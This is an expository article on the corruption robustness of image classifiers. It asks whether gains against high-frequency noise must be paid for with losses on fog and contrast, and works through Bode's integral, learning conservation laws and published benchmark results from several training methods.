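In a linear feedback loop, one number at each frequency describes the response to a wave of any size. A classifier may keep its label when a weak wave is added to the image but change it when the wave is slightly stronger. Its Fourier heat map therefore depends on the size of the waves. The error in the map also can't exceed 100%.

The raw scores behind the label seem a better counterpart to the output in Bode's integral. A network's Jacobian is a table of how much each score changes when each pixel changes slightly. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) describes a way to control how much of the Jacobian is at low and high spatial frequencies, and reports that changing that balance affects robustness to both corruptions and attacks.

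The size of the Jacobian at each frequency could be the classifier's version of a sensitivity function, but its total across frequencies isn't fixed. Multiplying every score by two doubles the Jacobian at every frequency and leaves every label unchanged. We could instead measure each frequency's share of the Jacobian, but shares add up to 100% by definition, so we can't learn anything about robustness from their fixed total.

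A classifier also has too few outputs for the multivariable version of Bode's integral. Emami-Naeini and de Roover extend the integral to systems with several inputs and outputs by replacing |S| with the absolute value of a determinant, which combines the amplification in all directions. A determinant exists only if there are as many outputs as inputs, but a CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores. If the classifier were linear, at least 3,062 independent changes to the pixels would have no effect on any score. A classifier has to discard most of its input to work, whereas a controller that meets Bode's conditions can't remove disturbances so completely without amplifying others.

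The baselines also differ. Bode's sensitivity function compares a system with the same system with its controller off. The equivalent for a classifier might be a program that guesses at random. The natural model makes fewer errors than that program on all 15 corruptions in Yin and colleagues' table. By contrast, under Bode's conditions, no stable controller can do better at every frequency than having no controller. For classifiers, a trade-off appears only when researchers compare one trained model with another, and the total then depends on which model they use as the baseline.

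### Conservation laws for learning

Nobody appears to have published a Bode-type theorem for the robustness of classifiers. The closest results are conservation laws about what a program can learn. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes a version in which every learning program averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems.

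For example, suppose a program has to label each of two new pictures as a cat or a dog. There are four possible answer keys. Whatever the program guesses, it gets both right under one key, one right under two keys, and neither right under the last, so its average accuracy is 50%.

This total is exact because every answer key counts equally. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts the law but points out that equal counting makes sense only in a uniformly random universe. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* similarly argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. The law is even less relevant to fog. The definition of fragility assumes that fog doesn't change the correct label, but the law gives answer keys that label foggy trucks as dogs the same weight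 as those that label them as trucks.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved a more useful equality for kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the values at training points. The method uses a formula, called a kernel, that rates how similar two points are. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel regression. The "learnability" of a pattern measures how much of it the prediction recovers. For the waves in the example below, it ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

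In one of their examples, the points are ten positions around a circle and the patterns are ten waves of different frequencies. If the training set contains four of the positions, the learnabilities of the ten waves add up to exactly 4, whichever kernel the program uses. This is because the total equals the sum, over all ten positions, of how much each position's value contributes to its own prediction. That contribution is 1 at the four training positions, where the prediction fits exactly, and 0 at the other six, whose values the program isn't given.

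A kernel that makes one wave easier to learn therefore makes others harder. Simon and colleagues found that wide networks approximately obeyed this law. It is a conservation law across frequencies in a system without feedback or time, but it conserves the ability to learn patterns from limited examples, not robustness to changes in the input. The conserved total also grows with the training set. Trained on all ten positions, the program learns every wave perfectly, so no trade-off remains.

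The same paper looks at robustness separately, through the steepness of the learned function, since a steep function changes a lot when its input changes slightly. In experiments on spheres of increasing dimension, Simon and colleagues found that the learned functions were not generally much steeper than the true ones. This is evidence against the idea, which many researchers suspect is true, that high-dimensional inputs make this kind of vulnerability inevitable.

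Other theorems set an upper limit on the robustness of every classifier, but no lower limit. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that a smooth generator produces each picture from a list of random numbers. If L is the most a picture can move per unit of change in those numbers, then in one case more than 80% of pictures are within a distance of 2L of a picture that gets a different label. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves a limit that depends on the size of the picture, and describes a classifier that comes within a constant factor of it.

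These limits are upper bounds on robustness. A model well below a bound can become more robust to everything at once, and two models can fall short of it by different amounts. Neither theorem implies that a model that becomes less robust to fog must become more robust to noise.

### What would be the fixed budget?

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) fits classifiers better than Bode's theorem does because it doesn't need a feedback loop. In HOT, a designer minimizes the average loss under a forecast of disturbances. Training minimizes the average error on the training pictures, which act as the forecast. A model can therefore do badly on disturbances missing from those pictures, as a model trained on clean photographs does on noise and one trained on noise does on fog.

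Lu offers a similar explanation for why weight decay made a network less robust to Gaussian noise. The network may have become "over-specialized" to clean, smooth pictures and lost redundant features that would have helped it when noise damaged the rest. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis directly.

The analogy with HOT is imperfect because, in its resource model, money spent on flood protection does nothing against fires. In tests by Yin et al., Gaussian augmentation also helped with glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, so protecting a classifier against one disturbance can also protect it against others that nobody expected.

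It is also unclear what the fixed budget would be. It could be the size of the network or the number of training images, but engineers can build larger networks and collect more images or generate new versions of existing ones.

The most plausible candidate for a conserved quantity is the evidence in each test picture. Like the limit on code lengths in data compression, it can't be increased. But it forces a trade-off only on a model that uses the evidence as well as possible, and the naturally trained models are far from that. AutoAugment, the learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions without adding any evidence to the test pictures. It also raised accuracy on uncorrupted pictures from 96.3% to 96.9%, even though it prepared the model for a wider range of pictures.

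HOT therefore gives a good reason to expect fragility to whatever the training left out, but it doesn't imply that training can't change the total amount of fragility.

### Gains and losses on 15 corruptions

Even without a theorem, total fragility might be constant in practice. We can test this with Yin's CIFAR-10 results, shown in the next table. Yin and colleagues published the accuracies and the mCE scores, which appear here as ratios instead of percentages. The rows for fragility and the geometric mean are calculated from their table. The high-pass model has a fixed filter that removes the lowest frequencies.

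| Measure | Natural | Gaussian | Adversarial | AutoAugment | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 | 93.8 |
| Average accuracy on corruptions (%) | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 | 67.5 |
| Average fragility (points) | 19.0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 26.2 |
| mCE | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.43 |

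The geometric mean is the closest of these measures to Bode's integral. To calculate it, we divide a model's error on each of the 15 corruptions by the natural model's error, average the logarithms of these ratios, and exponentiate the average. A model whose gains and losses cancelled, as they do in Bode's integral for a stable loop, would score 1.

None of the totals is constant, and the measures rank the models differently. The adversarially trained model has the lowest average fragility, about a third of the natural model's, but a worse mCE. Adversarial training made errors on clean pictures much more common, and mCE counts those errors while fragility leaves them out.

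The Gaussian model's mCE of 0.98 looks like conservation, but its geometric mean of 0.76 looks like a clear improvement. They differ because mCE is an ordinary average of error ratios, which gives large losses more weight than large gains. An error ratio can fall by at most 1, from 1 to 0, but can rise by much more. For example, if a model halves its error on one corruption and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so their ordinary average is 1.25, while their geometric mean is 1.

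Adding up the gains and losses separately makes this clearer. These sums, too, are arithmetic on the published table.

| Unit | Gaussian: gains / losses | Adversarial: gains / losses | AutoAugment: gains / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | 137 / 52 | 94 / 39 | 135 / 3 |
| Error ratio, as distance from 1 | 4.33 / 4.08 | 2.89 / 4.13 | 5.53 / 0.09 |
| Logarithm of the error ratio | 6.81 / 2.65 | 3.74 / 2.70 | 7.84 / 0.09 |

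The Gaussian model's gains and losses nearly cancel in the middle row, but its gains are more than twice its losses in the other two. In the middle row, its loss on fog counts for 1.80 because the natural model made few errors there. Its gain on shot noise counts for only 0.76, although it is larger than the fog loss in percentage points.

### How the choice of corruptions settles the total

The total also depends on which corruptions are in the benchmark. On brightness, contrast and fog, the Gaussian model's errors are 1.49, 2.42 and 2.80 times the natural model's, an average of about 2.2. On the three types of noise, its errors average 0.30 times the natural model's.

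The number of kinds of fog or noise in a benchmark is arbitrary. Yin's 15 corruptions include three types of noise and five of blur but not frost, which was among the original 15 and which *FastDINOv2* classes as low-frequency. If the benchmark counted brightness, contrast and fog 2.8 times each, the Gaussian model's logarithms would add up to zero, and fragility would appear to be conserved. But the same weights would give the adversarially trained model a geometric mean of about 1.15, so the total would still vary with the training method.

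AutoAugment is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. It did worse than the natural model only on pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. For its logarithms to sum to zero, pixelation would have to be counted about 88 times. The high-pass model made more errors than the natural model on every corruption, so no set of positive weights could bring its total to zero.

Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast transformations before training because the benchmark tests those corruptions, so its gains don't come from training with those transformations. On ImageNet, AutoAugment improved accuracy on 11 of 12 corruptions and lost about three points on zoom blur. The geometric mean of its error ratios there was 0.84, and clean accuracy rose by one point.

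The mCE also depends on the choice of baseline. Ford's natural model was ten points more accurate on low contrast than Yin's. If we replace only the contrast figure in Yin's baseline with Ford's, the Gaussian model's mCE rises from 0.98 to 1.19, so the benchmark would show a substantial overall loss for the same model.

These results rule out a fixed total for any of the measures in the table, at least across this set of models. The models' clean accuracies differ, but AutoAugment's is within a point of the natural model's, so that difference is a weak defense of conservation in its case. A stronger defense is that the 15 corruptions leave many possible changes untested, and AutoAugment was in fact less robust than the natural model to waves at some frequencies. Yin and colleagues expect trade-offs of this kind and advise researchers to look for the new weaknesses that their methods create.

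### A fairer test

A better experiment would start from a set of perturbations that nobody chose by hand, such as every wave that a 32-by-32 pixel grid can represent. All but four of these waves need two versions, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, which can be combined to make a wave with any phase. This gives 1,024 patterns in each colour channel, and any additive change to a picture is a weighted sum of them.

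Even with a complete set of waves, testing one wave at a time can't predict everything a nonlinear model will do. The model trained on fog noise, for example, became more robust to slow waves but less robust to fog. The experiment should therefore also test random mixtures of waves, and weaken the waves already in each picture, one band of frequencies at a time. Weakening all the bands together would reproduce low contrast.

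Testing waves of only one size can also hide losses in robustness. In Soklaski's tests, the most damaging wave of the size that Yin's group used already reduced an ordinary model's accuracy to chance, and a model can't get much worse than that. It would be better to find the smallest size at which each wave changes the label, and then average the logarithms of those sizes. That average would also be closer to Bode's integral than an error rate is.

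Researchers would have to choose the weights before seeing any results. Equal weights for all waves would follow Bode, while weights based on how often each disturbance occurs would follow HOT. The choice could decide the outcome. Noise training does most of its harm in the eight cells around the centre of the heat map, which make up less than 1% of the map. If we weight each cell by the energy that a typical photograph has there, using the 1/k² rule, those eight cells carry nearly 30% of the total weight.

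The models should also be equally accurate on clean pictures. Researchers could train several versions of each model, with different amounts of noise or different attack limits, and compare those with matching clean accuracy. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that its method gives considerable robustness to both low-frequency and high-frequency waves, while an earlier form of adversarial training reduced clean accuracy and robustness to low frequencies. Comparing the two methods at equal clean accuracy would show whether the newer one makes the model more robust or only more accurate in general.

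Each method, including natural training, would need several training runs to measure how much its total varies between runs. If the totals of models with the same clean accuracy differed between methods by more than this variation, fragility would not be conserved under that set of perturbations and weights. If the totals stayed the same across very different methods, theorists would have a specific equality to try to prove.

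## Can training protect a model at both ends of the spectrum?

Gaussian augmentation prepares a model for one kind of corruption, so an obvious remedy is to train on several kinds at once. If engineers knew every corruption a model would encounter, they could train on all of them. It is harder to determine whether varied training also protects a model against corruptions that were not in its training data.

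### Training on every corruption but one

Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 13 corruptions. They trained a separate model for each corruption and severity level, using the other 12 corruptions at the same severity, then tested it on the one left out. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over the five severity levels. The clean score is averaged over all these models.

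| Test pictures | Natural training | Trained on the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 |

Accuracy on the unseen corruption rose in 12 of the 13 cases. The exception was brightness, where accuracy fell about as much as it did on clean pictures.

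The fog result is the most informative because it shows that training on noise doesn't have to make a model worse in fog, as long as the training includes other corruptions too. The models trained on shot, speckle and impulse noise still did slightly better in fog than the natural model, unlike the model trained with Gaussian augmentation alone.

The gain on fog was tiny, even with brightness and contrast changes in the training set. The gains on noise were much larger, but a model tested on shot noise had trained on speckle noise, which looks very similar. Training at the same severity as the test also used information that wouldn't be available in practice. The eight-point gain on contrast depends on the baseline, since Ford's natural model did even better on contrast without such training.

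Both Yin's group and Saikia and colleagues cite a less encouraging 2018 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which found that models trained on some distortions often fail on others. The two findings are compatible because a dozen corruptions cover a much wider range than one or two, and most of the corruptions that Yin's group left out closely resembled one of the other 12. The group's experiment provides little evidence about corruptions unlike any in the training set.

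It doesn't refute the middle claim either, because each score in the right-hand column comes from a different set of models, and no model was tested on all 13 corruptions.

### Noise training that seems to cost nothing

In 2020, Evgenia Rusak and colleagues reported that noise training alone gave strong results on ImageNet-C without the expected losses elsewhere. The next table shows part of a comparison of ResNet-50 models by Saikia and colleagues, which includes a network trained this way on speckle noise. Clean error is in percent, and each corruption error is a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same corruption. Lower is better for both. The noise column averages the three noise types.

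| Training | Clean error | Noise | Fog | Contrast | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 82 | 66 | 71 | 78 | 80 |
| Adversarial | 46.2 | 93 | 118 | 111 | 92 | 88 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 51 | 66 | 70 | 77 | 80 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 67 | 65 | 57 | 59 | 64 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 63 | 61 | 53 | 68 | 74 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 45 | 54 | 48 | 50 | 61 |
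| Two networks trained as in the row above | 24.0 | 42 | 53 | 46 | 49 | 61 |
| Two frequency experts | 22.7 | 35 | 53 | 35 | 56 | 66 |

Speckle training cut the error on noise by more than a third and did not increase the error on any of the 15 corruptions. AugMix, the blend of random transformations, reduced the error on all 15 corruptions and on clean pictures. Taken at face value, these results refute the middle claim for this benchmark, because a single network improved on some corruptions without getting worse on any.

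The fog score of 66 both before and after speckle training could be seriously misleading. Ford and colleagues found that the compressed public files of ImageNet-C can hide almost exactly this kind of loss, so we would expect an unchanged score if a real loss had been hidden. AugMix's improvement on fog, from 66 to 65, is too small to be reassuring. Its improvement on contrast is much larger, but AugMix includes two transformations that stretch or even out a picture's contrast, so the network had trained on somewhat similar changes.

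Some of the adversarially trained network's losses persist on compressed files. The network did worse than the standard one on 13 of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, and improved only on glass blur and pixelation. Much of this is a general loss of accuracy, since its error on clean images nearly doubled. But the damage was greatest on fog, brightness and contrast, where it made more errors than AlexNet.

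### One network for each end

Saikia and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by training one network for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones. They then averaged the two networks' predicted probabilities for each class.

The low-frequency expert is the simpler of the two. It starts from a network trained with varied augmentation and then trains further on pictures with altered contrast. The high-frequency expert trains further on Gaussian noise and blur, and its training also includes a penalty on the output of its first layer. If x is one of the maps that this layer produces, the penalty is proportional to its total variation:

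$$\text{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\left(|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|\right)$$

The sum is large when neighbouring values differ a lot, so the penalty pushes the network towards smooth maps that fine grain barely disturbs.

This penalty moves the weakness to low frequencies without any noise in the training pictures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding it to AugMix lowered average error over the corruptions from 40.9% to 35.9%, but the network got worse on brightness, contrast and fog, and its clean error rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. Clean error doesn't always rise, though: in a different design, MNasNet, the penalty lowered it by 0.2 points and corruption error by six.

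Two networks tend to do better than one, so the contribution of the division of labour should be measured by comparison with other pairs. The next table gives errors in percent on the 100-class subset.

| Pair of networks | Clean | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Both with AugMix | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Both with AugMix, noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| One with noise and blur, one with contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
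| The same, with the smoothness penalty on the first | 11.7 | 25.9 |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on noise, blur and contrast. Dividing these among separate networks lowered corruption error by only 0.6 points more than training a pair of networks on all of them, and it raised clean error by 0.4 points. This gives little support to the idea that a model needs a specialist network for each end of the spectrum.

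On the full ImageNet, the experts beat a pair of identically trained networks on 11 corruptions, tied on fog and snow, and lost on motion blur and zoom blur. Contrast and the three kinds of noise account for more than half of the total improvement. Those gains are the least impressive because the training included contrast and Gaussian noise, a practice Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers to avoid. Performance didn't improve on fog, which was not in the training.

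The losses on blur may come from the low-frequency expert, since contrast training also hurt performance on blur in the smaller experiments. Even so, the experts did better than the standard network on all 15 corruptions and on clean pictures. Compared with AlexNet, fog is harder for them than noise, the reverse of the standard network's pattern, because their performance improved on both but more on noise.

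Tests on real weather give some independent support. DAWN is a collection of 1,000 road photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. When Saikia and colleagues cut out the objects and had their networks classify them, the error in fog was 26.3% with standard training, 19.0% for the identical pair and 17.7% for the experts. The results were less consistent when the networks also had to find the objects. The experts had a higher precision score than the identical pair in snow (33.4 against 24.2), but a slightly lower one in fog (24.9 against 25.4) and rain (24.9 against 26.2).

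Another way to reduce losses is to adjust a network after training. Batch normalization normally rescales a network's signals using averages from the training pictures. Saikia and colleagues recalculated those averages from unlabelled pictures with the corruption being tested. This lowered the standard network's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and the experts' from 47.9 to 41.2. In terms of highly optimized tolerance, it replaces a forecast of the disturbance with a measurement. The method only works if enough pictures with the same corruption arrive together.

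### Waves of every frequency

One could train a model on the same waves that the Fourier heat map uses to show where it is fragile. Soklaski and colleagues added single waves to the transformations that AugMix draws on. They sampled each wave's frequency evenly from low to high. Sampling evenly among the waves themselves would have favoured high frequencies, because there are many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones.

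The table gives percent error rates on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet, averaged over four training runs. The test waves had a phase not used in training, and the larger ones were up to twice the size of any in training.

| Test pictures | Flips and crops only | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 27.0 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Waves of size 1, average | 24 | 12 | 6 |
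| Waves of size 1, worst wave | 83 | 38 | 8 |
| Waves of size 4, average | 68 | 53 | 19 |
| Waves of size 4, worst wave | 90 | 90 | 44 |

Average error under waves of size 4 fell from 68% to 19%, and clean error also fell slightly. This is the strongest evidence so far against a fixed total over the heat map.

The figures for size 1 also limit how much the new model can have lost at any single frequency. The new model's error under the worst wave was 8%. The ordinary model's error was 5.7% on clean pictures, and adding a wave is unlikely to have made it more accurate. So the new model can have done at most about two points worse on any wave of this size. For waves of size 4, the loss at a single frequency could be much larger, because the new model's error under the worst wave is still 44%.

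CIFAR-10-C is uncompressed, so file format can't explain these results. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, adding waves to AugMix improved robustness to several kinds of noise and digital fault by more than ten points. Soklaski and colleagues name contrast and impulse noise as exceptions, so one low-frequency weakness, contrast, remained. Given these exceptions, their claim of "no loss" in robustness to a wider variety of corruptions is too strong.

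The model's loss of robustness to contrast changes fits the faint-signal explanation, since training with added waves would teach a model to rely less on weak patterns at every scale. Frequency alone wouldn't predict this loss, because the model had become more robust to low-frequency waves.

It is less clear why random waves worked so much better than the fog noise that Yin's group tried. One possibility is that a single wave looks nothing like an object, so a network can learn to discount it without ignoring the coarse shapes beneath. Fog noise combines many slow waves into blotches that look more like real shading. AugMix probably also helped. With waves as the only transformation, average error on CIFAR-10-C fell just to 18.1%, and clean error rose to 6.3%.

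More variety doesn't always help, though. Adding changes of brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness to AugMix left the average error on CIFAR-10-C at 10.9%, even though these changes overlap with the corruptions in the test.

### Coarse pictures first, then noise

More recent methods have tried to control frequency during training in other ways, and *FastDINOv2* combines two. For the first three-quarters of training, the network receives images shrunk to half their width and height, which removes fine detail. For the last quarter, it receives full-size images with Gaussian noise in a random square patch of each.

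The small pictures were meant to save computing time, but they also changed the network's weaknesses. The next table gives percent accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The baseline trained for 250 passes and the other two networks for 200.

| Test pictures | DINOv2 baseline | Small pictures first | Small pictures first, then noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Contrast | 51.5 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
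| Fog | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4 | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| Pixelation | 51.8 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 46.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |

Starting training with small pictures made the network better on all four low-frequency corruptions and worse on all four kinds of noise. This is the opposite of what one might expect from a network that spent most of its training on coarse structure. The researchers' explanation is that the network focuses on the fine detail introduced late in training, so it relies on that detail more once training ends.

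These results alone make fragility look almost conserved. The network gained a total of about 10 points across nine corruptions and lost a total of about 15 across the other ten, so its average accuracy barely changed. Its weakness moved towards high frequencies, the opposite of what happens with noise training.

Adding the noise patches breaks the pattern. The two changes pull a network in opposite directions, but they didn't simply cancel each other out. Accuracy on Gaussian noise almost doubled compared with the baseline, and the gains on contrast and fog remained. The combined method improved accuracy on 16 of the 19 corruptions, and the remaining losses were 2.6 points on pixelation, 0.6 on elastic stretching and 0.3 on zoom blur.

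The improvement on fog is less than one point, and the doubts about compression apply here too. The heat maps also show the network making more errors than the baseline at middle-to-high frequencies, so some fragility did move to frequencies that the 19 corruptions hardly test.

A bigger worry is that the six-point gain in average robustness disappeared at larger scale. When the researchers applied the method to a larger network and the full ImageNet, its error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for the baseline, and its clean accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 77.8%. Training was still faster, taking 10.3 days instead of 16.6. The method could also still have improved robustness to noise, with losses on other corruptions offsetting the gain in the average.

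### Penalties that favour coarse features

A less resource-intensive approach changes the training objective instead of the training pictures. Weight decay is the most familiar example. Lu found that it improved accuracy on low-resolution pictures by more than six points and raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5%, but made the network less robust to Gaussian noise.

This moved a weakness between two kinds of damage to fine detail, not from one end of the spectrum to the other. Low resolution removes fine detail and pixel noise obscures it, and a network can apparently get better at handling one and worse at the other. Lu tested only one small network and didn't test fog or contrast, so we can infer little from the result about low-frequency robustness.

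*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* compares two penalties designed to improve robustness. One penalizes the early layers for responding differently to a picture and its blurred copy. The other, a contrastive penalty, pulls the network's internal descriptions of pictures in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The paper also includes push-pull inhibition, a change to the network's filters modelled on biological vision. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

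| Test pictures | Baseline | Blur penalty | Contrastive penalty | Push-pull filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| Noise, four types | 51.5 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 65.5 |
| Blur, five types | 70.9 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Fog | 70.8 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 64.9 |
| Contrast | 53.8 | 52.6 | 54.6 | 49.7 |
| All 19 corruptions | 68.3 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 70.3 |

Push-pull filters closely reproduce the 2019 pattern, with a 14-point gain on noise, a six-point loss on fog and a four-point loss on contrast. The effect comes from the network's design, with no noise in training, so it is harder to attribute the trade-off to something peculiar to noisy training images.

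The blur penalty improved robustness to blur but slightly reduced it at both ends of the spectrum. Nearly all of the loss on noise came from impulse noise, where accuracy fell by 7.5 points, while accuracy on the other three noise types hardly changed. The network improved only on what the penalty trained it to handle, which doesn't look like a shift along the spectrum.

The contrastive penalty had the most even results, with small gains on fog, contrast and brightness and a small loss on noise. But it raised accuracy by 1.4 points on clean images and by an average of only 0.8 on corrupted ones. Fragility is defined here as the rise in error caused by corruption, so the network became slightly more fragile overall, including to fog and contrast. It made fewer errors on corrupted images because it was a better classifier in general.

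Except for the push-pull results, these differences are small, and the baseline is weak. Lu's network, which has the same basic design, reached 92% on the same clean images even without weight decay. Differences of about a point on an undertrained network may disappear with better training.

### Learning from event cameras

An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so when it moves across a scene, it picks up edges well and flat areas hardly at all. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) uses this property to train ordinary classifiers. One network first learns from event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. A second network then learns from the original pictures to match both the correct labels and the first network's predictions.

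The researchers measured high-frequency robustness by adding noise near the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. The table compares their method with others on the same network design, a ResNet-34. Stylized training uses pictures with textures taken from paintings, and the edge-map method replaces the event recordings with line drawings that a program made from the original pictures.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost under high-frequency noise |
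|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 29.6 |
| Event camera | 69.7 | 12.2 |
| Edge maps | 71.1 | 35.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| Stylized pictures | 72.2 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 1.5 |

The event-trained network lost less than half as much accuracy as the standard one, even though it never trained on noise. Under low contrast, elastic stretching and severe pixelation, however, it kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the standard network did. Kihara and colleagues attribute these losses to a reliance on continuous edges, which stretching distorts and heavy pixelation breaks up. Low contrast leaves edges in place but makes them fainter, so this loss again suggests that the network ignores weak signals.

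The method therefore mostly moved the weakness, and it lowered clean accuracy by four points. Ordinary good training also provides some of the same benefit. When the researchers retrained both networks for longer with heavier augmentation, the event-trained network's advantage under high-frequency noise shrank to 4.2 points, and its advantage against small adversarial attacks disappeared. In tests of those attacks on five network designs, the method didn't help in 11 cases, 10 of which involved the two largest designs.

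The edge-map result is a reason for caution about explaining robustness by shape. That network also learned from outlines and did better than the standard one on sketches, but it was more fragile to high-frequency noise. Noise creates false edges, which a network that relies on edges has to learn to tell from real ones.

### More data and larger networks

A larger training set might reduce both weaknesses without being designed for either. In the comparison by Saikia and colleagues, a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger collection with about 21,000 classes, did better than the standard network on all 15 corruptions and on clean pictures. The noise score fell from 82 to 63 and the fog score from 66 to 61, which narrowed the gap between them from 16 points to about two. Noise training can also close that gap, but here fog and contrast improved along with noise.

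That is an older network and a modest amount of data by current standards. *FastDINOv2* describes the robustness of large self-supervised models as appearing only with very large networks and datasets. When the training data comes from the web, however, it is hard to separate the effect of scale from the effect of prior exposure to corruptions, which Li, Klein and colleagues warned about.

Average scores keep improving. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 66.5 for the same design trained with a modern recipe, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a larger and more recent network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 75.7% to 80.7% and then 84.0%. Better general training has lowered average error on corruptions by about as much as many methods designed for the purpose, although an average can't show whether performance on fog and noise improved equally.

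Their own method, *Suppress and Diversify*, identifies internal units whose output changes little when a picture is corrupted. During training, it replaces less stable units with altered copies of these, for example with their weights flipped. It lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C for all 11 networks in their main comparison, by 1.3 to 7.6 points, and usually reduced clean accuracy by about one or two points. The method doesn't target any one frequency, but it still helped less on ImageNet-C̄, a second benchmark with different corruptions, where four of the networks got slightly worse.

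Yang and colleagues also found that stable units become rarer in the deeper layers of a network, under both Gaussian noise and fog. When they switched off half of the units in the first stage, networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy for all 15 corruptions. However, they ranked the units separately for each corruption, so this result doesn't show that keeping one set of units would protect a network at both ends. That could work if the same units are stable under noise and fog. Otherwise, choosing which units to keep brings back the trade-off inside the network.
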